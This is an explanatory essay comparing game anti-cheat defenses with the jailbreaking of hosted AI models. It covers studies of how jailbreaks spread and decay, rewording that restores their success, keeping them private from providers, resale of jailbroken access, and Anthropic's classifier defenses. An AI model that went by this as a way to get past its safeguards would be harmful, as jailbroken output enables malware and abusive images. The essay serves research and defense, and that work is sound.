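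This calculation assumes that cheaters join matches independently, but they may play in groups. Several would then infect the same match, and a given rate of infected matches would imply more cheaters than the calculation suggests. The result is also the share of players in an average match who cheat, not the share of accounts. EA bans most cheaters within their first few matches or hours of play, so many accounts can cheat briefly without infecting many matches.

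This may help to explain another of EA's figures. In mid-2026, about 1.24% of active accounts did not meet the full TPM requirement, and EA said that most of these were faking compliance or had links to cheating or automated play. If only half of them, or 0.62% of all players, had been cheating in ordinary 64-player matches, about a third of matches would have been infected, several times the published rate. So many of those accounts must have played very little, or done something that didn't count as harming a match.

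### The cost to honest players

Kernel-level software could read almost anything on the PC, so players have to trust the publisher not to misuse it. Many objected when Riot introduced Vanguard, which runs even when they aren't playing. Collins and colleagues found that Vanguard disables some of Windows' protection against changes to the kernel so it can install its own defenses. A flaw in such a program could seriously harm players who have never cheated.

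EA chose a less intrusive design than Vanguard's for its anti-cheat, Javelin. EA says Javelin runs only while a protected game is open and removes itself after the player uninstalls the last protected game. This is easier to justify, but it means Javelin can't watch the PC from the moment Windows starts, as Vanguard can.

An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, while an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer. Less severe faults also affect many people. In October 2025, EA fixed a conflict with an AMD graphics feature that had stopped 45,000 players from launching their games. In August 2026, EA traced an increase in game crashes to a conflict between its anti-cheat, a preview version of Windows and the low-level code in some processors.

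Anti-cheat can also ban people who have done nothing wrong. EA's Apex Legends, another shooter, switched to Javelin on 29 September 2026 (2game.info, *Apex LegendsのBANが新アンチチートで51%増 処分の遅れも認める*, 2026). Javelin initially banned about 4,000 people a day, and more of them than expected were using cheats made for the old system. It now bans 51% more cheaters than its predecessor (Kicevski, *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement*, 2026).

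But a mid-November update wrongly banned about 1,000 people, and the developer, Respawn, had to reverse the bans. A separate mistake caused wrongful hardware bans for certain devices. Respawn had also initially left some of Javelin's deeper protections off to avoid disrupting honest players' games. Some cheaters stayed in matches for up to four hours after Javelin detected them, so more bans didn't necessarily mean fairer matches.

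EA says Javelin's false positive rate is below 1%, but doesn't say what it is a percentage of. If it means the share of bans that are wrong, up to 40 of the 4,000 daily bans in Apex Legends could have been mistakes. If Javelin instead wrongly banned 1% of honest players, then with one cheater among 3,200 players, it would ban about 32 honest people for every cheater it could catch. EA presumably means the share of bans, but the second case shows how accurate a detector has to be when almost everyone is honest.

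Some people use banned tools for reasons other than cheating. Battlefield 6 won't run alongside certain programs that change what a player's buttons do, because cheaters use them to automate their aim or hide devices. EA accepts that disabled players may rely on such tools. It recommends official products such as the Xbox Adaptive Controller instead, which helps only if those products can do what the player needs.

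Security requirements also exclude some honest customers. A few weeks after Battlefield 6 launched, EA_Leeuw reported that 1.5% of its PC players couldn't turn on Secure Boot. EA knew early on that cheaters could fake TPM compliance, but it made allowances for motherboards with faulty TPM support. It then worked with manufacturers on fixes and introduced an in-game notice, which it expected to affect about 1% of active players. Those players could still play.

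EA acknowledged that this delay let cheating increase slightly. About 100 days passed between the mass switch to faking compliance and strict enforcement, a little longer than the 90 days' notice that slowed the revocation of Blu-ray players. In both cases, the defender could have acted sooner, but that would have disrupted a larger number of honest customers.

EA has listed two other Windows security features as requirements since launch but has still not enforced them. In August it was considering requiring them only from players whose PCs send suspicious data, or only in ranked matches and official tournaments, which would let most people play without them.

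## Anti-cheat on the game's servers: hidden information, delayed bans and costly accounts

Security checks on a player's PC depend on what the PC reports, and cheaters can fake that. A publisher has more control over its own servers, which it can use to withhold information from players, study how they play and close accounts, whatever software a cheater runs at home. Most big publishers now combine these defenses with anti-cheat programs on the player's PC, such as Vanguard and Javelin.

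### Withholding information

A badly designed online game lets a player's PC work out the result of a fight and report it to the server. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* by Alangari and Alharbi (2025) describes an experiment with a simple game of this kind, in which a cheater could win by altering a single message. Once the server calculated the result itself, altering the message had no effect. According to Riot Games' *VALORANT Anti-Cheat*, Valorant's server also decides how players move, so a cheat can't move its user across the map just by reporting a new position.

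This doesn't stop wallhacks, which show cheaters their opponents through walls. A wallhack alters nothing in the match and only displays information that the PC has already received. Riot's solution, called Fog of War, is to avoid sending that information. Paul Chamberlain, Valorant's anti-cheat lead, explains the method in *Demolishing Wallhacks with VALORANT's Fog of War*:

1. Before each update, the server checks whether each player could see each opponent.
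2. If so, it sends the opponent's position as usual.
3. If not, it sends nothing more about that opponent and tells the player's PC to hide the character, whose last known position is now out of date.
4. When the opponent comes into view, the server sends whatever the player missed.

The first step was the hardest to get right. Chamberlain's prototype drew one line from the player's viewpoint to the center of the opponent's body. If a ledge covered the center, the opponent stayed invisible even when other parts of the body were exposed. Drawing ten lines to different points worked better but still missed some cases and took ten times as much computation.

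Network delay caused another problem. An opponent could step around a corner before the message with their position arrived, and would then seem to appear from nowhere. Chamberlain therefore had the server extend the space an opponent occupies in the direction they are moving, so that it would start sending their position slightly before they came into view. If an opponent runs at five meters a second and the server allows for a tenth of a second of movement, it starts sending their position when they are half a meter from coming into view.

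The early system used half of the server's processing time and roughly halved the update rate. A ten-player match needed more than 350 checks per update, and Riot wanted 128 updates a second. At ten lines per check, one match would have required about 450,000 lines a second. Riot then divided each map into small cells and calculated in advance which cells could see one another, so the server only had to look up the answer. Fog of War now takes less than 2% of the server's time, and it improves performance overall because the server sends fewer messages.

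It also caused bugs elsewhere in the game. If a hidden opponent began defusing the bomb, a player who then came around the corner would see them standing normally, because the message about defusing had never arrived. Riot's engineers built a shared system to fix such problems. Chamberlain says this was possible only because work on Fog of War began early in development and engineers across the team were willing to help. Adding a similar system to a finished game would presumably be much harder.

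Fog of War has to reveal opponents slightly early, so a wallhack still gives some warning. Chamberlain says only that the system "drastically reduces" the time for which positions are available. Fog of War also doesn't stop aimbots, which aim at opponents the player can already see. PC Gamer's *Valorant's war against cheaters escalates as aimbots and wallhacks appear* reported that during the game's test period in 2020, players posted what looked like an aimbot, and one player found a streamer using a graphics trick to see through poison clouds.

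Within those limits, the defense should last. Even someone who understands every line of Valorant's code can't read a position that the server hasn't sent, so the program contains no secret that one expert could find and share with everyone else.

### Judging players by how they play

An aimbot's output looks like ordinary aiming, so a server has to check whether a person could have produced it. Activision does this in Call of Duty to find users of the Cronus Zen and XIM Matrix, devices that alter a player's inputs to steady their aim. According to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), the company looks for timing and precision that no one could achieve with an ordinary controller or mouse, because users can configure the devices in too many ways for it to look for one signature. The update doesn't give an error rate.

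The accuracy figures in academic studies look impressive. One system that Alangari and Alharbi reviewed detected aimbots in Counter-Strike with 98.9% accuracy. Another scored above 99% in Minecraft, but its data came from 13 people. Alangari and Alharbi found that the precision of FairFight, a commercial system that analyses play on the server, remains proprietary.

As with Javelin, even 99% accuracy may not be enough when so few players cheat. Riot Games put the rate of scripting (using a program to automate some of one's play) in League of Legends, its older team game, at under 0.25%. At 0.25%, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest players would flag about four of them for every cheater it caught.

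Watching players for longer makes detection more accurate. In one study of automated players in a Quake-style shooter, accuracy passed 95% after 200 seconds of movement, and false accusations became rarer with longer observation. But cheat makers adapt, and Riot says some scripts add random delays, which makes it harder for people to tell a beginner using a script from a professional.

Players' reports are an unreliable way to identify cheaters. According to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (March 2025), over 60% of reports of cheating in Call of Duty: Warzone were about console players, even though the company detected very few cheaters on consoles. Many of the accused had probably used a legitimate ability that shows where opponents are.

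Most Call of Duty bans come from automated systems that staff have reviewed, rather than from someone deciding each case. David Andrews, who runs security for the series, said in an interview that the evidence includes players' inputs, sudden changes in their results and replays of whole matches (summarised in GamerHeadlines' *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews*, 2026).

These systems can still ban innocent players. In October 2024 Activision admitted that it had banned legitimate accounts, according to Dexerto's *CoD developers admit RICOCHET Anti-Cheat incorrectly banned accounts*. A cheat maker claimed that attackers could get innocent players banned on purpose and had done so to thousands. That number is hard to trust, but a detector that outsiders can trigger against legitimate users gives them a way to harm those users.

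### Why companies delay bans

Cheat makers can learn from bans which parts of a cheat are being detected. Suppose a seller changes three things in a cheat and its users lose their accounts that evening. The seller can undo the changes one at a time on test accounts until the bans stop. If the bans arrive two weeks later, after several more versions, it is much harder to tell which change led to them. Companies therefore often wait after detecting cheaters and then ban many accounts at once, in a "ban wave".

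Riot Games blocks cheats immediately where it can. But where a visible block would make the detection method easy to study, Riot's anti-cheat software, Vanguard, detects the cheat silently, and Riot issues the ban later from its servers. In League of Legends, Vanguard cut the number of games a cheater plays before a ban from more than 45 to fewer than 10. Riot says most of the remaining delay is deliberate.

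That delay hurts honest players. A normal League match has ten players, so a cheater who completes ten games affects other people up to 90 times. Some of those affected are teammates who win because of the cheater, but their victories don't mean much.

Andrews agrees that every ban gives cheat makers information, but he no longer sees large ban waves as the main answer. According to GamerHeadlines, he prefers to stop cheaters before they reach a match, remove the rest quickly and keep developing new detections. Whether to delay bans probably depends on how fast a company can replace a detection once cheat makers understand it, so a company with only one good method has more reason to keep it secret.

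### Valve's trap in Dota 2

In February 2023 Valve permanently banned over 40,000 accounts from Dota 2, a team strategy game. The cheaters had used software that read information the game stored on their PCs but did not show to players. Valve said in its announcement, quoted by Dot Esports, that fixing the underlying flaws was a priority but that it had also decided to remove the people who exploited them.

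Once Valve understood how the cheats worked, it released an update containing a section of data that the cheats could read but the game never read during normal play. Every account in the ban wave had read this section. Valve said this gave it "extremely high confidence that every ban was well-deserved", in an announcement reproduced in *Dota 2's smart honeypot setup lured out 40,000 cheaters* (Kicevski, 2023).

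That confidence seems reasonable. Behavioral detection can confuse a cheater with an exceptionally good player, but skill can't make the game read data that it never uses. The trap could in principle have caught someone whose software read the game's data for an innocent purpose, but Valve's rule covers that case too. Anyone, including a professional, who runs a program that reads data from the game during play risks a permanent ban.

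The trap worked on a large scale because the cheats belonged to one family and used the same method. When thousands of cheaters rely on one discovery, the defender can catch them with a single update.

However, a trap like this works best while cheat makers don't know it exists. According to PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap before banning them*, Valve gave up that secrecy to make a public example of the cheaters, and said it expected people to develop new exploits. The 40,000 bans are good evidence that the trap identified cheaters accurately, but they don't show that cheating became rare, because Valve didn't say how many cheaters escaped the trap or came back with new accounts.

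### Limiting the damage before a ban

Activision has tried to reduce the harm that delayed bans do to honest players. It sometimes stops a cheater's weapons and vehicles from doing damage, studies the cheater, and then issues a permanent ban. It disrupted more than 55,000 cheaters with such measures in August 2025, according to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025). But cheaters notice when their guns stop working, and some ask about it on social media. Cheat makers therefore find out quickly that Activision has detected something, though not necessarily how.

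A quieter option is to match suspected cheaters with one another. Activision moves accounts into a separate pool when their results change suddenly, or when a new account does improbably well. In March 2025 this pool held less than 0.15% of players. An expert playing on a new account could presumably be moved there without cheating.

The pool also includes anyone who joins a suspect's party, since cheaters could otherwise escape it by playing with friends. By September, over 75% of the people in the pool were there because of someone else in their party. If suspects were still 0.15% of players and made up a quarter of the pool, about 0.6% of all players would have been in it. Activision now tells players when they are affected, which is fairer to the innocent but also alerts cheaters.

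The company can also undo some of the harm. When it bans a cheater from Call of Duty's ranked mode, it refunds the ranking points that the cheater's recent opponents lost. Initially, these refunds went back two weeks. The company may also take points from people who won alongside the cheater.

### Making a new account expensive

A ban costs a cheater roughly what it costs to get back into the game. If a replacement account costs $20, the cheater pays $10 a game if it lasts two games but only $2 a game if it lasts ten. Deliberately delaying bans therefore makes cheating cheaper, at least until the company uses what it has learned in the meantime.

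A paid game has an advantage against cheaters, because a banned player may need to buy another copy. Valorant is free, and Koskinas writes that no ban from it is truly permanent. He says the most persistent cheaters spend thousands of dollars on accounts and hardware. High costs therefore deter most people, but not the most committed cheaters.

Requiring a phone number is one way to make a banned account harder to replace. GamingTrend reported that in 2026 Activision started requiring text-message verification for new free-to-play accounts on PC. A cheater can get another number, but doing so after every ban is a nuisance.

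Publishers can also ban the PC itself. Riot brought full hardware bans to League of Legends in May 2024, according to GamesRadar+. TechSpot's *Activision says the global video game cheat market could be worth* (2026) reports that Activision issued more than 70,000 new hardware bans in August 2026. Cheaters respond with "spoofers", which give the game a false identity for the machine.

One countermeasure is remote attestation, in which the PC sends evidence about its security settings to Microsoft, which decides whether those settings are genuine. Activision argues that this is much harder to fool than a local check, whose result a cheat can change. Remote attestation still relies on evidence from the cheater's PC.

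Valve has tried to make cheaters risk an account they care about. In September 2023 it banned 90,000 "smurf" accounts in Dota 2, which are extra accounts that people use to cheat, play against weaker opponents or misbehave without consequences. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve bans thousands of Dota 2 smurfing accounts, threatens greater future punishments* reports that Valve had traced each one to its owner's main account, and warned that it might punish main accounts in future. Smurfing continued after the warning, and in December 2024 Valve banned another 65,594 accounts for smurfing and win trading (fixing matches), according to GosuGamers' *Dota 2 bans over 65,000 accounts for smurfing and win trading*.

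In April 2025, Fortnite's publisher, Epic Games, reduced the punishment for a first cheating offense to a one-year ban from matches; a second offense brings a lifetime ban (*Where can I learn more about the changes to cheating offenses?*). Epic wants to give former cheaters a chance to learn from their mistakes. The policy may also give them a reason to wait out the ban instead of buying another account.

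### The market in replacement accounts

Strict bans create customers for account sellers. Activision (2022) warned that cheaters were looking for "fresh IDs" as the company disrupted the illicit account market. By 2026, sellers offered stolen accounts, older accounts and accounts ready for ranked play (Kicevski, 2026, *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight*). A buyer doesn't have to build up a new account, and someone else may already have passed the phone check or paid for the game.

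Nobody knows the size of this market precisely. The security firm Intorqa estimates that cheat subscriptions bring in $3.5 billion a year and related services another $5 billion, as SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026) reports. The second figure covers spoofers, account sales and paid help with raising a player's rank. Intorqa's range for the whole market is $5.1 billion to $13.8 billion, according to TechSpot.

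Intorqa sells security services to game companies, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its $3.5 billion estimate for subscriptions covers just 15 games, yet it is almost 50 times the highest estimate by Collins and colleagues for the 80 cheat-selling websites they studied. Collins and colleagues left out some sellers, but even so, the two estimates are too far apart for either to be a good guide to the total.

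Activision is also going after the sellers. By September 2026 it had disrupted 375 reseller operations and helped shut down 31 main cheat vendors. Kicevski points out that resellers often offer the same product under different names, so these numbers may overstate how many different cheats disappeared.

Some cheaters replace banned accounts with stolen ones, which harms players who have never cheated. One in three gamers say someone has hacked their account in the past two years, according to Activision figures reported by TechSpot. Activision encourages players to turn on two-factor authentication, which makes accounts harder to steal. This could raise the price of stolen accounts, but it doesn't stop people from creating new accounts to sell.

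## How people find and share jailbreaks

Most people who cheat in online games depend on software that a skilled programmer wrote. A jailbreak is only text, so anyone who can use a chatbot can try to invent one. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. They exposed failures in each big company's new model within hours of its release, according to *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023).

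### The first year of public sharing

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. It counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' own labels.

These jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which posted only one. Just 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most productive account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

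Hundreds of people contributing jailbreaks in one year is a lot compared with Denuvo, which sometimes had only two people working against it. But many of those contributors were probably varying the same few ideas. *Don't Listen To Me*, a 2024 user study, asked people to attempt jailbreaks, and 41 of the 43 participants in its "expert" groups imitated existing ones to some degree.

Shen and colleagues sorted similar jailbreaks into 131 clusters, which they call "communities". Over 90% of the clusters contained fewer than nine jailbreaks, and these lasted 42 days and involved two accounts on average. The 11 larger clusters averaged 208 days and 24 accounts. The researchers suggest that users copy and vary jailbreaks that work well. That is plausible, but a cluster with more texts will also tend to cover more accounts and a longer period, however well its jailbreaks work.

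Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached other websites an average of 23 days later, so a company that watched Reddit and Discord could have had about three weeks to respond before a jailbreak reached a wider public. The earliest large cluster of jailbreaks began on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023 and appeared on other forums and Discord about a month later.

That head start was disappearing by the end of the study. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreaks, but from September the websites supplied more than 75%. Two of the newer large clusters appeared only on one site, FlowGPT. Some users had also begun to package a jailbreak with a model, so that others could use the two together without copying anything.

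One cluster, which the researchers named "Anarchy", spread much more slowly. People sharing it on Discord wanted to avoid detection and asked others not to post it on public platforms. It took 109 days to reach the websites, almost five times the average, and 142 days to reach Reddit. It last appeared in the data 159 days after its first appearance, about 17 days after it reached Reddit.

A single case isn't enough to show that the jailbreak stopped working because of publicity. But the Discord users understood that a jailbreak, unlike a crack, can stop working once it becomes popular, because the provider then has a copy to study and a reason to act.

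### How long a jailbreak keeps working

Shen and colleagues measured how long jailbreaks circulated, which isn't the same as how long they worked. People may keep posting a jailbreak after it stops working, or abandon one that still works because they have found a better one.

The study's closest measure of how long jailbreaks keep working was a test of 55 jailbreaks from the larger clusters on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023. Of these, 39 succeeded less than 10% of the time. OpenAI had apparently added a new defense, but light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective jailbreaks from 48% to 86%. So a jailbreak may stop working while slightly reworded versions still succeed, much as a few changes can make a game cheat work again after an update.

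In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) examined votes on JailbreakChat for evidence that jailbreaks changed over time. This website, which has since closed, listed universal jailbreaks and let users vote on whether they worked. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of its data from February to December 2023, covering 76 jailbreaks. The dominant jailbreaks changed gradually over those ten months.

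The votes also can't be used to measure how many days a jailbreak keeps working. People who voted for a jailbreak have little reason to come back and withdraw their votes when it stops working. Shen and colleagues also report that the site stopped updating after May 2023. If so, the later votes may mostly reflect changing opinions of old jailbreaks.

Piet and colleagues used the votes to simulate what a provider might see. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. They assumed that beginners pick the jailbreaks with the most votes and experienced users pick those gaining votes fastest. They attached a harmful request to each jailbreak, added about 900 more jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, and mixed in 19,650 harmless messages from real users.

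A classifier trained on the first month of data, and allowed to flag one harmless message in a thousand, missed 5.5% of jailbreaks by the last month. A version retrained every week missed only 0.3%.

After the first month, the retraining didn't need people to label messages. Each week the classifier labelled the new messages, and the researchers retrained it as if all those labels were correct. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's classifier to recognise nearly all of this week's. Having people label every message gave no better result.

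However, the method depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. When the researchers gave the classifier only one week of human labels and then retrained it weekly on its own labels, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, even with a looser limit on false alarms. It missed 0.2% when it received human labels every week.

It also depended on jailbreaks changing gradually. Piet and colleagues tried two older methods that generate jailbreaks automatically, which produced text unlike anything in the training data. The retrained classifier caught only 10% of the successful jailbreaks from one method and 14% from the other.

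A second defense did better, catching 51% and 79%. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, and checks whether a test model answers them. It therefore detects a universal jailbreak by its effect rather than its wording. But it was less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it alongside the classifier to find new types that staff can add to the training data.

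These results probably overstate how well the classifier would work against real attackers. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the classifier and didn't adapt to it. They also left out jailbreaks spread over several messages. Game cheat sellers test their products against the latest anti-cheat, and a serious jailbreaker could do something similar.

### A newer collection, and why the numbers don't match

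Between January and May 2025, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 distinct prompts for attacking AI models (*PrompTrend*, 2025). They found 42.9% of them on Discord, 31.3% on Reddit, 18.2% on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the rest on security forums. The paper describes these as the places where the prompts were first seen, but it didn't track how they spread, so some of the Discord prompts may have started elsewhere.

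The researchers altered each prompt in 71 ways and tested the variants on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Of all attempts, 2.0% produced harmful content. The rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken both. Prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for those from GitHub.

Someone who copied a jailbreak from Discord may have had a better than 2.8% chance of success, because some of the 71 alterations probably spoiled prompts that had worked as posted. People can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 35 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and the provider may close the account before one succeeds.

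Another table in the paper gives success rates of 11% to 17%, with no explanation for the difference. That table covers exactly one-ninth as many tests, so it may count an altered prompt as successful if it worked on any of the nine models. That would roughly fit an average of 2% per model.

The three studies' main figures look as if they belong on one scale, but they measure different things:

| Study | Jailbreaks tested | What the figure measures | Result |
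|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 55 from the largest clusters of 2023 | Attempts that got an answer from GPT-3.5 | 68.5% |
| Piet and colleagues | About 3,900 messages from 2023, mostly simulated | Jailbreaks that a classifier missed in the last month | 5.5% without retraining, 0.3% with it |
| Gasmi and colleagues | 198 from 2025, each altered in 71 ways | Attempts that got harmful content from nine models | 2.0% |

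Safeguards improved between 2023 and 2025, but jailbreaks probably did not become 34 times less effective. Shen and colleagues chose jailbreaks from the largest clusters, which probably included more of the effective ones. Many of their questions were also fairly mild, such as requests for legal or financial advice, and five of the six models they tested answered between 41% and 60% of the questions without any jailbreak.

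The figures from Piet and colleagues don't measure how often jailbreaks succeed. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier may still fail because the model refuses, and one that the classifier catches might have failed anyway.

The number of jailbreaks depends on the definition. Three people who checked a sample of Shen and colleagues' labels agreed with one another almost perfectly, but when Piet and colleagues examined 2,674 distinct prompts from the same project, they kept only about 900 as universal jailbreaks. Many of the others were role-playing scenarios designed to produce one kind of explicit story.

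All three studies are also limited to places that researchers could get into. If the Anarchy cluster is typical, the jailbreaks people most want to preserve are the least likely to appear in those places. Gasmi and colleagues suspect that the most sophisticated attacks stay in private or criminal forums. The public record may therefore make jailbreaks look weaker and shorter-lived than they are.

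### Why people make them

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with those most active in public discussions of jailbreaking. They included software engineers, researchers, an artist and a cannabis farm worker. Most jailbroke models in their own time because they were curious or enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. A typical attempt took between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

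Some jailbreakers had more serious reasons. One wanted to show that the safeguards would fail against a clever opponent, and that the head of OpenAI was therefore wrong to think he had the technology under control. Others liked the attention, and one had written a post about ChatGPT that 100,000 people saw. A few hoped jailbreaking would get them a job. This was plausible, since AI companies were using the public collections of jailbreaks and urgently needed people who could find flaws.

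Inie and colleagues compare jailbreaking with cracking the copy protection on games, which many people did as a hobby rather than for money. The resemblance is close. The fail0verflow group hacked consoles partly for fun, and the Denuvo cracker Voksi had a grudge, which may be similar to wanting to prove an AI company wrong.

A cracker can become famous for a crack without making it less useful, because the publisher can't change the copies people already have. But a jailbreaker who shows off in public may help the provider fix the problem, so people who want a jailbreak to keep working have good reason to stay quiet.

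All 28 interviewees said they meant no harm. Inie and colleagues chose people who shared their work openly, and they acknowledge that criminals would be unlikely to admit harmful intent to them. The interviews are good evidence about hobbyists in the first weeks of ChatGPT but provide little evidence about people who sell jailbreaks or use them to commit crimes. They are also nearly four years old, and if finding a jailbreak now takes an expert many hours, fewer people will do it casually.

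Frustration with refusals may have become a more important motive since then. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledged complaints from many users that the safeguards on its Fable 5 model were too broad. In November, *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) reported that AI companies were cracking down on reverse engineering with their models, which some people were doing to hack their own devices.

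These users resemble the hobbyists who wanted to run homebrew on a console. Michael Steil argued that console makers made enemies of those hobbyists by locking them out along with the pirates. If he was right, an AI company that blocks harmless projects gives skilled people a reason to look for jailbreaks that others can then misuse. The complaints show that users are annoyed, but not that they respond with jailbreaks. They can switch to another model instead, and Koebler expects device hacking to move to open-weight models that people run themselves.

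### Selling access instead of jailbreaks

People who want to make money from jailbreaks have the same problem as the Discord users who kept Anarchy quiet. Anyone who buys a jailbreak can post it, and then nobody else needs to pay for it. A seller can avoid this by keeping the jailbreak secret and selling access to a chatbot that already uses it.

Kriminal.ai appears to work this way. The service advertises to cybercriminals and promises to answer anything, according to Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (August 2026). It is on the open web, where Google lists it, and its public page has five price levels and a cryptocurrency checkout. The security company ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

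In September, sellers on a hacking forum offered another service, Luciferus, by subscription as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Markovic (2026) reported in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that the security company Sophos found Luciferus could generate malware.

This is like the market in game cheats, and even more like restreaming pay television, because the seller passes on the output of a genuine service. The customer doesn't need skill or an account with the AI company.

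Someone who resells access to a hosted model through one jailbreak and a few accounts can lose every customer at once if the provider fixes the jailbreak or closes the accounts. The seller then has to find replacements, as cheat sellers do after an anti-cheat update. A seller who runs an altered open-weight model avoids this risk, but can offer only what that model can do. Buyers can't tell which kind of service they are getting from the word "uncensored" in an advertisement.

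### Suing the sellers

Some sellers use other people's accounts. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft calls the network behind the scheme Storm-2139 and says its members collected customers' login credentials that were exposed online, used them to get into AI services, and altered what the services could do. It says they then resold access, with instructions for making harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities.

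The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said the seizure had led some members to turn on one another, and that others had posted personal information about its lawyers.

Microsoft got further in two months than Denuvo did in its first two months of pursuing voices38. Stolen credentials probably also made Microsoft's legal case easier, because using someone else's account without permission is a familiar kind of computer crime. The case is less relevant to someone who types a jailbreak into their own account. That person has usually broken the provider's terms of service and may lose the account, but it is much less clear that they have broken the law.

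### Researchers and the ban on circumvention

Some of this uncertainty remains under American copyright law. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exceptions to the DMCA's ban on circumvention. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exception to test AI models for bias and other harmful behavior.

The office recommended against the exception because it thought the researchers' main problem was the companies' control over their own platforms, not the ban on circumvention. Even with an exception, a company could still suspend a researcher's account. The decision didn't make jailbreaking illegal, but it left researchers dependent on the companies' permission. Some companies invite researchers to look for jailbreaks, and even pay for the results.

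A researcher who studies a hosted AI model needs the provider to keep their account open, and losing it may end the project. Johansen and his collaborators didn't have this problem with DVDs, because they could study a DVD player on their own computer for as long as they liked.

### Shutting down a model because of a jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government acted against a provider instead of the people making jailbreaks. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

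The order didn't give details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak helped find a few minor software flaws. It said these flaws were already known and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

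A senior government official saw the matter differently, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The two sides may have been judging different things. A jailbreak that has produced only trivial results so far can still be worrying if it shows that someone has got past a safeguard against serious attacks.

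The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other techniques.

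Paying customers lost both models completely for nineteen days. AACS LA had to give 90 days' notice before revoking a Blu-ray player, a longer period, but customers could keep watching films during that time. A demonstration involving a few minor flaws had led to much more disruption than the jailbreak itself was known to have caused.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the American use of export controls, and says that AI companies need to consider whether to check their users' nationality. Such checks could let a company obey a similar order without cutting off everyone. They would also make anonymous accounts harder to get, which would inconvenience both resellers of jailbroken access and many customers who have done nothing wrong.

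## Hosted models guarded by classifiers and account controls

Anthropic responded to a jailbreak of Fable 5 by withdrawing the model from every customer. The provider of a hosted model usually has less drastic options. It can put classifiers between the user and the model, retrain them when someone gets past them, and decide how far to trust each account. This section starts with Anthropic's classifiers because the company has paid people to attack them and published detailed results.

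### Training a classifier from written rules

A chatbot has to be helpful and suspicious at the same time, and many jailbreaks exploit that conflict. A separate classifier only has to decide whether to block an exchange. But it needs a great many examples to learn from, and real conversations about making chemical weapons are presumably rare. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company produced the examples with the help of its own model, Claude:

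1. The company writes a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. A recipe for mustard is fine, for example, but a recipe for mustard gas is not.
2. Claude uses the rules to write large numbers of questions and answers on both sides of the line.
3. The company varies these examples by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
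4. It trains one classifier to judge what the user sends and another to judge what the model writes. It also trains them on ordinary harmless questions, so that they don't block too much.
5. When someone uses the model, either classifier can stop the exchange.

The second check matters because a jailbreak is useful only if it produces harmful text. An attacker may find a strange wording that the first classifier doesn't recognise, but the answer still has to get past the second. The defense is also renewable. If a new kind of jailbreak appears, the company can update the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

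### Three tests of the first version

Anthropic began with a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent a total of more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded.

However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. A classifier that blocked everything would have passed the same test, so the result is weak evidence that a company could protect a product people want to use.

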